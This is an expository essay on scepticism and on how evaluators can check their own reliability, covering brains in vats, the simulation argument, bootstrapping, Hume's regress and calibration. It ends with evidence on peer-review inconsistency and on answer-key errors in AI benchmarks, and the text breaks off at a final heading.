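Brueckner noticed that the second premise assumes that there are cars, which the sceptic disputes. He weakened it to "if my word 'car' refers to anything, it refers to cars". Sally can be sure that this sentence is true whatever language she speaks, but she can't be sure what it means unless she already knows that she is outside the vat. In the vat, "cars" would mean whatever vat-speakers use it for, and the conclusion would concern something other than real vats. Wright's related version includes the premise that, in the language of vat-speakers, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats. Bob Hale accepted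 Wright's premises about the speaker's own language but objected to this one. Only someone outside the vat can truly say it, so anyone who relies on it has assumed the conclusion.

Ted Warfield tried to avoid this by starting from a thought. Sally can tell without looking around that she is thinking that water is wet. A brain in an otherwise empty world could not think this, because it has had no contact with water. So she is not such a brain. The encyclopedia entry objects that this makes other knowledge far too easy to get. If a thought's content depends on things outside the thinker, and Garrison can tell by reflection alone that he is thinking that Donald is clueless, he can deduce that Donald exists without ever having met or heard of him. But nobody can learn of another person's existence this way.

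The entry defends a more modest argument that starts from the sceptic's first premise, that Sally knows that having a body entails not being a brain in a vat. To know this, she must have the concept of a brain in a vat. By the causal constraint, no lifelong brain in a vat has that concept. So if the premise is true, Sally is not a brain in a vat, and she can come to know this by working through the reasoning. The claim that she can't know it would then be false. Sally doesn't beg the question, because the sceptic supplied the premise.

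This seems to be the best form of Putnam's argument, but it depends on the causal constraint, a disputed theory of meaning. Thomas Nagel also pointed out that a sceptic could accept the argument and restate the worry, saying that perhaps they can't even think the truth about their situation because they lack the concepts for it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not help someone who was only recently put in a vat. If the scientist took Sally's brain last night, Sally had spent years around cars and had learned words such as "brain" and "vat" in the usual way. Her words would still refer to the ordinary things this morning, so if she thought "I am a brain in a vat", she would be right.

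### Would a simulated person be wrong?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, grants the sceptic that we can't rule out having spent our whole lives in a computer simulation, but denies that our ordinary beliefs would then be false. On his view, someone who has always lived in a simulation still has a body and a car, made of atoms that are themselves made of bits. He therefore rejects the sceptic's premise that having a body entails being outside a simulation.

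He breaks the simulation hypothesis into three claims: that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, that computation underlies physics, and that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. Many religious people accept something like the first, some physicists have taken the second seriously, and Descartes held something like the third. None of them implies that there are no chairs. If we add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, the claims together describe exactly the situation of someone in a lifelong simulation. So that person should conclude that chairs have a surprising underlying nature, much as people did when they learned about quantum mechanics.

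One objection to Chalmers is that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He answers with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physics, however it runs and whether or not anyone intended it as a simulation. The second is that the computation must also connect to people's experiences in the right way, which rules out a weather model running alone in an office. Another objection is that the brain is really in a dark room. Chalmers replies that a person's beliefs are about the things they interact with, wherever their brain is. When a person in a simulation thinks "I am in Tucson", "Tucson" refers to the simulated city.

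Like Putnam's, this reply is weaker for recent victims. Chalmers imagines that someone put him in a simulation yesterday and gave him the experience of gambling in Las Vegas. His belief that he is in a casino there is false because he learned about Las Vegas in the outside world, and his belief is about that city. His belief that he was born in Sydney is still true. By contrast, a person created yesterday inside a new simulation, with false memories, has mostly true beliefs about the present and many false ones about the past.

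Chalmers's view remains controversial. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he again defends the claims that simulated objects are real and that we can't know we are not in a simulation. Terry Horgan argues against the first claim, and Christopher Peacocke against both.

### Giving the simulation a probability

Sceptics need only the possibility that we are brains in vats, but Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, gives a reason to think something similar might be probable. He assumes that a computer running a detailed enough copy of a brain's processes would be conscious. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, while a computer the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations every second. A technologically mature civilisation could therefore run a huge number of these "ancestor-simulations".

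Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that the interested ones run. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating its ancestors, and each interested one runs a million simulations. That averages 100 simulations per civilisation, so f_sim, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated, is 100/101, or about 99%. With only a thousand simulations each, it is about 9%. Bostrom thinks N, the number of simulations each interested civilisation runs, is enormous, so at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach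 the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do are interested, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

He then argues that if a fraction x of such people are simulated, and Sally has no information about which group she is in, her credence that she is simulated should be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and Sally has never been tested, her credence that she carries it should be 0.3. He recommends dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three options, so Sally's credence that she is in a simulation would be about one third.

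In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson attacks Bostrom's step from the fraction of observers who are simulated to the credence we should have that we are simulated. He distinguishes five readings of the principle behind this step and argues that two are false, two do not entail the conclusion, and the last entails it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to make. Jonathan Birch objects that Bostrom's estimates come from physics and computer science as we observe them, and that if we are in a simulation, it is unclear why we should trust those observations as a guide to the computers outside it.

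One third is much larger than the credence of 0.001 that Sally gave to the vat. If simulated people have no real cars, her credence that her car is in the lot can't rise above about two thirds, however carefully she looks. If Chalmers is right that a simulated car is a car, this limit disappears. But his argument requires a computation with an element for every particle. Bostrom's simulators would save effort by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic details only when someone looks. They might also edit the brains of anyone who noticed a mistake. In such a simulation, Sally might be right about her car but wrong about the electrons in it.

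Observation can sometimes bear on Bostrom's hypothesis, but not on the sceptic's perfect vat. Bostrom says that if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, this would be strong evidence against the first two options, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation.

### Is the ordinary world a better explanation?

Jonathan Vogel and Michael Huemer reject the claim that Sally's evidence supports the vat and the ordinary world equally. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which explains it better, and Vogel applied this method to scepticism in 1990. For the vat to account for all of Sally's experience, the computer needs a stand-in for every object, such as a file for each car, with values in place of the car's size and position. In an ordinary world, it follows from what it is to be a solid object in space that two cars can't occupy the same parking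 space. Two computer files could contain the same position, so the program needs an extra rule to prevent it. The vat hypothesis has to add such rules wherever the ordinary world gets the result from geometry, which makes it more complicated without explaining anything more.

Huemer gave a Bayesian version in 2016. If Sally lives in an ordinary world with working senses, she should expect stable, coherent experiences. A scientist with a brain in a vat could give it almost any experiences, and most possible sequences of them would look nothing like a normal life. Suppose for simplicity that an ordinary world guarantees coherent experience and that one vat program in a thousand produces it. If Sally starts with odds of 1 to 1, coherent experience changes them to:

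1/1 × 1/0.001 = 1000/1

The sceptic can tailor the hypothesis to the evidence by supposing that the scientist chose a program that would give Sally exactly the life she has had. This hypothesis predicts her experience perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But it covers only one thousandth of the ways she could be in a vat, so its prior probability is 0.0005 instead of 0.5. The odds against it are 0.5 to 0.0005, which is again 1000 to 1, because tailoring the hypothesis raises its likelihood and lowers its prior by the same factor.

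Huemer's argument is consistent with the result that walking to the lot leaves Sally's odds of being in a perfect vat unchanged. The perfect vat is a tailored hypothesis, and the argument concerns what the initial odds against it should be.

The figure of one in a thousand is the weak point. A scientist might well want the victim to have an ordinary life, and Bostrom's simulators would create lives like ours on purpose. If half of all vat programs gave coherent experiences, Sally's odds would improve only from even to 2 to 1. The sceptic can also ask why simple theories should be more probable than complicated ones. Both theories fit Sally's experience, so Vogel and Huemer need to justify their starting probabilities without appealing to observation. If they can, theirs is the only reply here that gives Sally a reason to favour the ordinary world that a sceptic might accept. That reason has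 finite weight, so her credence stays below 1.

### What all checking takes for granted

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes published as *On Certainty* in the last years of his life, many of them in response to Moore. He thought it strange for Moore to say that he knew he had hands. If Sally really doubted whether she had hands, she would have no better reason to trust the eyes she used to check. Every investigation leaves some things unquestioned, and Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges a door turns on. When Sally checks whether her car is in the lot, she takes for granted that the world existed five minutes ago and that parked cars don't vanish. If she stopped to verify these things first, she could not check anything.

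Duncan Pritchard developed this into a reply to the closure argument in *Epistemic Angst* (2015). He keeps the closure principle but applies it only to beliefs formed by deduction. Someone who knows one claim, and comes to believe a second by competently deducing it from the first, knows the second too. Sally's conviction that she is not totally deceived does not come from deduction or any other reasoning, and Pritchard argues that it is not the kind of belief that could amount to knowledge, so the principle doesn't apply to it. She can therefore know that she has a body without knowing that she is outside the vat.

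Pritchard responds to the underdetermination argument with a separate view of perception. When Sally sees that her car is there, her reason for believing it is that she *sees that it is there*. A brain in a vat has no such reason, although it can't tell its situation from hers.

Critics reply that Sally can consider the vat hypothesis, reject it and say why, which looks much like believing that it is false. Another objection is that people may have different hinges. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and if neither side can give reasons for its deepest commitments, it is hard to see how either could be mistaken. Pritchard answers that everyone's hinges express the same general commitment, that they themselves are not radically wrong about the world, so different communities share much more than the example suggests. That may limit the disagreement,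 but it does not show that the shared commitment is true, and his account gives Sally only permission to rely on it.

### What philosophers think, and what each reply would give Sally

Few professional philosophers are sceptics about the external world. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, polled philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that 79.5% of the 1,764 who answered the question on this accepted or leaned toward non-sceptical realism, while 6.6% chose idealism and 5.4% chose scepticism.

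They agree much less about why the sceptic is wrong. Asked which response to scepticism is strongest, 931 philosophers answered as follows (they could choose more than one):

| Response | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 22.8% |
| Abductive (such as Vogel's) | 22.1% |
| Epistemic externalist (such as reliabilism) | 18.9% |
| Dogmatist (such as Pryor's defence of Moore) | 13.4% |
| Contextualist | 10.7% |
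| Semantic externalist (such as Putnam's) | 8.4% |
| Other | 26.8% |

Many philosophers accept a theory without thinking it gives the best answer to the sceptic. In the same survey, 54.6% favoured contextualism about knowledge claims, and 58.1% favoured externalism about mental content, the general view behind Putnam's argument. The question on scepticism was also only about which response is strongest, so a philosopher could choose one and still think it fails.

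None of the replies gives Sally certainty in the strict sense. Putnam's comes closest, because it is meant to prove by reasoning alone that she is not in a vat. But she would have to be certain of the causal constraint, and the proof would still not rule out that she was put in a vat last night. The table shows what each reply would give her if it were sound.

| Reply | What it rejects | What Sally gets |
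|---|---|---|
| Moore | That she can't know she is outside the vat | Fallible knowledge of both her body and being outside the vat |
| Dretske and Nozick | Closure | Fallible knowledge of her car, but not of being outside the vat |
| Lewis and DeRose | That one standard for "knows" applies in every conversation | Fallible knowledge by everyday standards |
| Reliabilism and safety | That knowledge requires evidence a vat victim would lack | Fallible knowledge, if her methods are in fact reliable |
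| Putnam | That she can't know she is outside the vat | Fallible knowledge that she is not a *lifelong* brain in a vat |
| Chalmers | That life in a simulation would make her beliefs false | Fallible knowledge of her car, but not of what underlies it |
| Vogel and Huemer | That her evidence fits both hypotheses equally well | Fallible knowledge, with a high credence that she is outside the vat |
| Wittgenstein and Pritchard | That closure applies to her most basic commitments | Fallible knowledge of her car, and only permission to go on assuming that she is not totally deceived |

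## Can an evaluator establish that its own judgement is reliable?

Even if Sally is not in a vat, she can wonder how far to trust her eyes, memory and reasoning. Reliabilists say that she knows where her car is if these work well, whether or not she can show that they do. Showing it would be reassuring, but she would have to rely on those same faculties to do so.

### The problem of the criterion

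The difficulty is ancient, and philosophers used to call it "the wheel". Chisholm (1982) paraphrases Montaigne's version in *The Problem of the Criterion*. We need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones. To know whether the procedure is good, we have to know whether it separates the true from the false. But we can't know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

Descartes compared checking one's beliefs to sorting a pile of apples so that the bad ones don't spoil the rest. Chisholm points out that people sorting apples already know how to recognise a bad one, while people sorting beliefs are still looking for a test. Looking for a good method of choosing between tests "just moves the problem to a different level", because they would then need a way to choose the method.

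Roderick Chisholm separates two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? A sceptic says we can't answer either until we have answered the other. "Methodists" start with a criterion and use it to work out what they know. John Locke, for example, held that a belief must come from sense experience in the right way. "Particularists" start with clear cases, such as G. E. Moore's knowledge that he has a hand, and use them to work out their criteria.

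Chisholm is a particularist. He thinks it is arbitrary to adopt a sweeping criterion before looking at any cases, and he complains that Locke's criterion, as Hume applied it, leaves us knowing little beyond our own present sensations. He advises trusting the senses unless something about the occasion, such as having been drugged, gives a reason for suspicion. But he also says every solution to the problem is ultimately unappealing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) gives some reasons to be unhappy with particularism. Philosophers who tried to fit their theories of knowledge to judgements about cases ended up with complicated, ad hoc theories, and several different theories can fit the same judgements equally well.

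Particularism is also least useful on hard questions, where an evaluator most needs help. It starts from clear cases, such as seeing a hand, and hard questions have few of them. The evaluator therefore has to borrow a criterion that worked on easier questions and hope that it still works.

### Where a chain of reasons ends

The same trouble appears when someone keeps asking Sally for reasons. She believes the car is in the lot because her friend says so. She trusts him because he has been right before, and she believes he was right because she remembers checking. If the questions continue, she can keep giving new reasons forever, return to a reason she has already used, or stop at a belief she gives no reason for. Philosophers call this choice Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic.

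Foundationalists think that she can properly stop, because some beliefs, such as that she seems to see a grey hatchback, don't need support from other beliefs. It is hard to find foundations that are secure enough to need no support but still informative enough about the world to support everything else. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another by fitting together, as the entries in a crossword do. But fitting together doesn't make beliefs true, since a long novel can be perfectly consistent, and so can the experiences of a brain in a vat.

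Infinitists accept the endless chain and say that Sally only needs to have a further reason available whenever someone asks for one. Critics answer that if each reason only passes along support from the one behind it, an endless chain has no support to pass along. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, argue that the problem looks different because reasons usually make their conclusions probable without guaranteeing them. The mathematics is explained below, with an argument of Hume's to which it also applies.

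### Checking perception with perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way to try is to check its track record. Suppose you look out of the window and think you see a goldfinch. Someone else can look to check whether you are right. They could use a camera instead, but somebody has to look at the photograph. If a second instrument reads the photograph, somebody has to read that instrument.

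He even imagines ecology so advanced that ecologists could work out where the goldfinch was, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But ecologists would have built this science from observations, and they would need more to apply it to your garden.

The evidence that trusting the senses works itself comes from the senses. People who rely on their senses make good predictions and usually agree with each other, but we learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that observers agree by listening to them. Alston suspects that perception is what he calls a basic source, meaning that any otherwise good argument for its reliability will use premises that come from perception. He does not claim to have ruled out every possible argument. He thinks it is plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic sources too.

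Suppose Sally lists many beliefs she has formed by looking, checks each one, and finds that 97% of them are true. She infers that her perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't one of her premises, so she has not simply assumed what she set out to prove. But she relied on her perception to check each belief. Relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable is called epistemic circularity.

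Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. He assumes, as Pryor does, that what people seem to see justifies their beliefs unless they have a reason for doubt. Sally is then justified in believing each item on her list, and she can reach the conclusion by ordinary induction. Alston thinks it would be arbitrary to require that she also have a justified belief that seeing is reliable. If seeing something is not enough without that belief, it is hard to say why the two together should be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable.

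The argument can't persuade anyone who distrusts their senses, because they won't accept the items on the list. It also can't give Sally what he calls full reflective justification, which would require her to show that she is justified in every premise she uses, and in every premise she uses to show that. She would soon need the reliability of perception as a premise. He concludes that nobody can have this kind of justification for any belief. We can support any one belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also support everything that support depends on. He sees this as a limit on what philosophers can hope for, and it doesn't undermine ordinary knowledge.

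That entitlement depends on Sally's experience being a good ground for belief, which she can't check from the inside. Someone with bad eyes could make the same kind of list, check it with the same bad eyes, and also arrive at 97%. Alston can say that this person's argument fails because their experience was never a good ground for belief, but they couldn't discover that from the list. He later tried to evaluate our sources of belief from outside by appealing to practical rationality. *Circularity and Stability* argues that this attempt fails, and that an appeal to coherence also fails if it is meant to provide an outside view.

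### The gauge that checks itself

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel used a similar case as an objection to reliabilism. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out in detail. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has never tested it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One morning she looks at it and reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So this time the gauge's reading matches the contents of the tank.

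Her eyes are reliable, so reliabilism counts her first belief as justified. The gauge is reliable too, so reliabilism also counts her second belief as justified, even though she got it only by reading the gauge. The third follows from the other two. The next day the gauge reads "half full", and she reasons the same way. After many days she has a long list of matches and no failures, although she has never looked in the tank. She infers that the gauge always matches the tank, and therefore that it is reliable.

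The problem can arise even without the final step from many matches to a general rule. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single "match" is enough for her to deduce that it is reliable.

The procedure looks worthless as a check because its false-accept rate is 100%. If the gauge were broken and the needle pointed at random, Roxanne would still read the petrol level from the needle and then find that the two agreed. Because she would record a match whether or not the gauge works, the matches should not change how confident she is that it works.

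Philosophers disagree about how a theory of knowledge should prevent bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argues that the problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the person has a justification for thinking that the source is reliable. That includes reliabilism, but also views like Pryor's and Alston's. The obvious solution is to require that justification first. Roxanne could meet this requirement by testing the gauge with a dipstick. It is much harder to see how anyone could meet it for perception as a whole, and James Van Cleve argues that any theory that blocks bootstrapping will be vulnerable to scepticism.

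Titelbaum thinks that what is wrong with Roxanne's investigation is that it could not have counted against the gauge. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions. Applied to Roxanne, they are that:

- she starts without any justification for believing that the gauge is reliable;
- she knows in advance that she will not end up with a justification for believing that it is unreliable;
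- she knows in advance that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so.

He argues that a correct theory of justification will not allow such investigations, except in some special cases, such as those involving memory loss. He compares them to a king trying to find out whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear love stories either way, so he should not be convinced even if they all happen to be true.

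Barnett thinks Roxanne makes her mistake earlier, when she concludes that the tank is full, because nobody may rely on a questionable source about anything. That seems right about an untested gauge, especially before a long drive through a desert. But it is hard to say what makes a source questionable. If merely asking whether a source is reliable makes it questionable, then anyone who asks whether their eyes are reliable has to stop relying on them.

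Titelbaum's requirement is the most useful for designing a check, because it does not depend on settling which sources people may trust at the start. It also allows some self-testing. If Roxanne drove for three hours without stopping and the needle rose, the gauge's readings would be evidence against it. (Titelbaum excludes this by having her brother use the car or add petrol every day, so that no pattern of readings is suspicious.) People can likewise catch some of their own mistakes by looking for contradictions. But looking for contradictions cannot reveal a consistent error, such as that of a gauge that always reads slightly too high or a person who always makes the same mistake.

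### Hume's endless doubts

Roxanne's procedure makes it too easy to vindicate a source. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that honest self-examination instead destroys all confidence.

Hume starts with arithmetic, where fallible people apply infallible rules. Mathematicians trust a proof more each time they go over it, and more again when their friends approve it, which would make no sense if they had been certain at the start. Merchants arrange their accounts so that errors will show, rather than relying on their accountants' skill alone. So a person's confidence in a sum should reflect how often they have been right.

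Evaluators can estimate how often they have been right, but that estimate is another judgement and could be mistaken too. Hume says that a rational evaluator must allow for this error, then for errors in that allowance, and so on forever. Each new doubt weakens the original belief a little until nothing is left of it.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, illustrate this with Maurice, who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. (He is right.) Suppose he gives himself a 0.9 chance of having added correctly, then gives that estimate a 0.9 chance of being sound, and does the same at every level. Many philosophers have read Hume as multiplying these figures:

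0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × … = 0.9ⁿ

After two levels Maurice's credence is 0.81. After ten it is about 0.35, and after fifty about 0.005.

Hume did not expect his argument to stop anyone believing things. He thought that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that repeated doubts about our own doubts are too strained to affect us much. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason. But that conclusion depends on the argument being sound. The philosopher David Stove called it the worst argument ever conceived by a man of genius, and there is a good deal wrong with it.

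### What is wrong with the multiplication

A credence near 0 in the answer 500,500 would mean that Maurice was almost certain it was wrong, but doubts about his own ability can't show that it is wrong. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, reads Hume's zero as having no opinion either way, which would be 0.5 on the modern scale. This reading removes that problem, but others remain.

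The main one, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain, is that simply multiplying breaks the rules of probability. Let A be the claim that the sum is 500,500, and B the claim that Maurice is good at long sums. Multiplying counts only the cases in which he is good at sums and gets this one right. He might also be bad at sums and get this one right anyway. The full formula includes both:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)

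Suppose Maurice has a 0.9 chance of getting a sum right if he is good at sums and a 0.3 chance if he isn't. If his credence that he is good at sums is 0.9, his credence in his answer should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. A credence of 0.81 would leave out the chance that he is right even though he isn't good at sums.

We can add a claim C, that Maurice's opinion of his own arithmetic is well founded, then another claim about his ability to judge that, and so on, using 0.9 and 0.3 at each level. The table shows his credence in the answer if the last claim in the chain is certainly true, and if it is certainly false.

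| Levels | Multiplying only | Full formula, last claim true | Full formula, last claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.804 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.769 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.752 | 0.745 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

With the full formula, Maurice's credence settles at 0.75, the solution of x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x). The last claim matters a great deal when there is only one level and hardly at all when there are ten, so the influence of the most distant doubt dwindles to nothing as levels are added. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that something does dwindle to nothing in the corrected argument, but that it isn't what Hume seems to have had in mind.

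An endless chain of reasons can support a definite credence in the same way. This helps infinitists but doesn't give them everything they need, because the 0.75 depends on the figures 0.9 and 0.3, and Maurice needs some reason to accept those.

Multiplying gives the correct result only if the terms it leaves out are all zero. For a long sum, this is nearly plausible at the first level, because someone who is bad at arithmetic will rarely get the right answer. But it also requires that nobody with an ill-founded opinion of their own arithmetic could be good at it, and many people are better at things than they have reason to think.

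For the same reason, a doubt about one's reliability can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Suppose Maurice has put his reliability at 0.9 and then reflects that the true figure could equally well be 0.84 or 0.96. The average is still 0.9. If he decides instead that it could equally well be 0.88 or 0.98, the average is 0.93 and he should be more confident than before. According to Millican, Thomas Reid objected that repeated reflection need not reduce a probability, and D. G. C. MacNabb later revived the point.

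Even if every doubt did lower the credence, and multiplying were correct, the result would not have to be zero. Hume claims that "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*", which is false. Suppose each doubt is a tenth of the size of the one before:

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 0.890

The factors fall short of 1 by 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which add up to 0.111…. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never less than 1 minus the total of their shortfalls, so this one stays above 0.888 however many factors there are. Nothing guarantees that Maurice's doubts will shrink this quickly, but Hume's argument requires that they don't, and he gives no reason to think so.

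Millican's more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to begin the regress. He imagines solving a quadratic equation, where a mistake will cost him $1,000. His record shows that he gets 95% of such equations right, so he should pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. It makes sense to question the 95% only if he has further information, such as a record of how accurate his past self-estimates were. If that record showed that he was right 98% of the time when he estimated 95%, the insurance would be worth only $20. To go up another level, he would need records of how well he assesses such records. Hardly anyone has these, and they would be unlikely to affect his confidence in his solution.

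The first part of Hume's argument still holds. Maurice should be a little less than certain of his sum, and his record is a good guide to how much less. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* notes that even Reid, who criticised the argument harshly, agreed that we can't use reason to defend reason.

### What an outside check adds

Roxanne can find out about her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Suppose she starts with even odds that the gauge works. A working gauge will agree with the dipstick on 95% of days, and a faulty one will agree by luck on 20%. If they agree on five days out of five, and the days are independent, her odds become:

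1/1 × (0.95/0.20)⁵ ≈ 2,400/1

A disagreement would have multiplied the odds by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. She learns more from checking the gauge against a dipstick for five days than she could from comparing the gauge with itself for any length of time, because the dipstick readings do not come from the gauge.

Calibration does the same for people by comparing how confident they were with how often they were right. If Maurice has a credence of 0.9 in each of a hundred answers and an answer key shows that seventy are correct, his credence in the next similar answer should be about 0.7. He might not have discovered this by reflecting on his abilities, because he would have been using the same judgement that produced the 0.9.

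Calibrating an evaluator requires questions with known answers, and the results apply to new questions only if those are like the test questions. Nobody knows whether White can force a win at chess, so an evaluator who wants to know how good they are at questions like that has to be tested on questions somebody can answer, and then assume that their skill carries over.

If a second mathematician wrote the answer key, Maurice can ask how often she is right, and a third mathematician could check her. (The same question applies to programs that verify other proof checkers.) Each new evaluator may add real information, as the dipstick did, but however many there are, nobody has checked the last one's work. If the first two mathematicians mark each other's answers instead, they will learn how often they agree, not how often they are right.

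Given Millican's point about records, it is sensible to stop checking when another level would bring no new information about anyone's performance. If Roxanne suspects that the dipstick has the wrong markings, she can have a garage test it against a measured amount of petrol, though the mechanic will still have to read the measuring jug by eye.

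## How often are experts wrong on hard questions, and how much do repeated checks help?

Roxanne could test her petrol gauge because a dipstick is easy to read. People who evaluate hard questions rarely have such a simple check, so they usually compare their answers with those of other experts. How much they learn depends on how often the experts are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same things.

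### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning, and committees of volunteer reviewers decide which papers it accepts. In 2014 its programme chairs chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that both committees finished reviewing:

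| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its new chairs repeated the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), against 35% for a lottery with the same acceptance rate. The figure falls to 16% if disagreements count as agreements whenever either committee had marked its decision as borderline. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for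 a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

These experiments measure how often committees agree. If every paper had a right decision, at least one committee was wrong each time two differed, so the average committee in 2021 was wrong at least 11.5% of the time. The experiment puts no upper limit on that figure, because two committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly.

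Some papers may also have no right decision. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part shared by all reviewers of the same paper, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder for the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, individual opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour, and two competent people can want different things from a paper.

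Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and bad at spotting strong ones. But citations measure influence, and people can cite a paper many times because it is wrong.

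A few of the 2021 papers give more direct evidence of error. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Replication is a better test of truth than a second opinion, because it produces new data. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The findings that failed to replicate weren't necessarily false, since a replication can miss a real effect, for instance if it has too few participants.

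### When the answer key is wrong

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key or an automatic test. The answer that the scorer treats as correct is called the ground truth, but it may be wrong. Several audits have found many errors in the answer keys of hard benchmarks.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a human review followed, and on 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. That figure covers the whole set, not a sample, but it includes faulty questions as well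 as wrong answers.

Errors were no more common in the hardest problems, called Tier 4, than in the rest. They affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%). Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 flawed Tier 4 problems but only 5 of the 128 others, which suggests that errors in Tier 4 problems were harder to fix.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, started out with more checking than most benchmarks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In a later audit of 138 of those 500, at least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

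OpenAI picked those 138 problems because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so the error rate for all 500 is probably lower than for the 138. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set, but nobody audited the rest.

Most of these faults made the benchmark reject correct answers. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A system could fix the bug properly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In the terms used for Sally's friend, these tests have a high false-reject rate.

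OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these 286 tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were found to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each task, and 249 were found to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

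Some of the Pro tests had the opposite fault and checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither the agents nor the engineers could have found any faults the filter missed in the other 445.

### Three error rates for one exam

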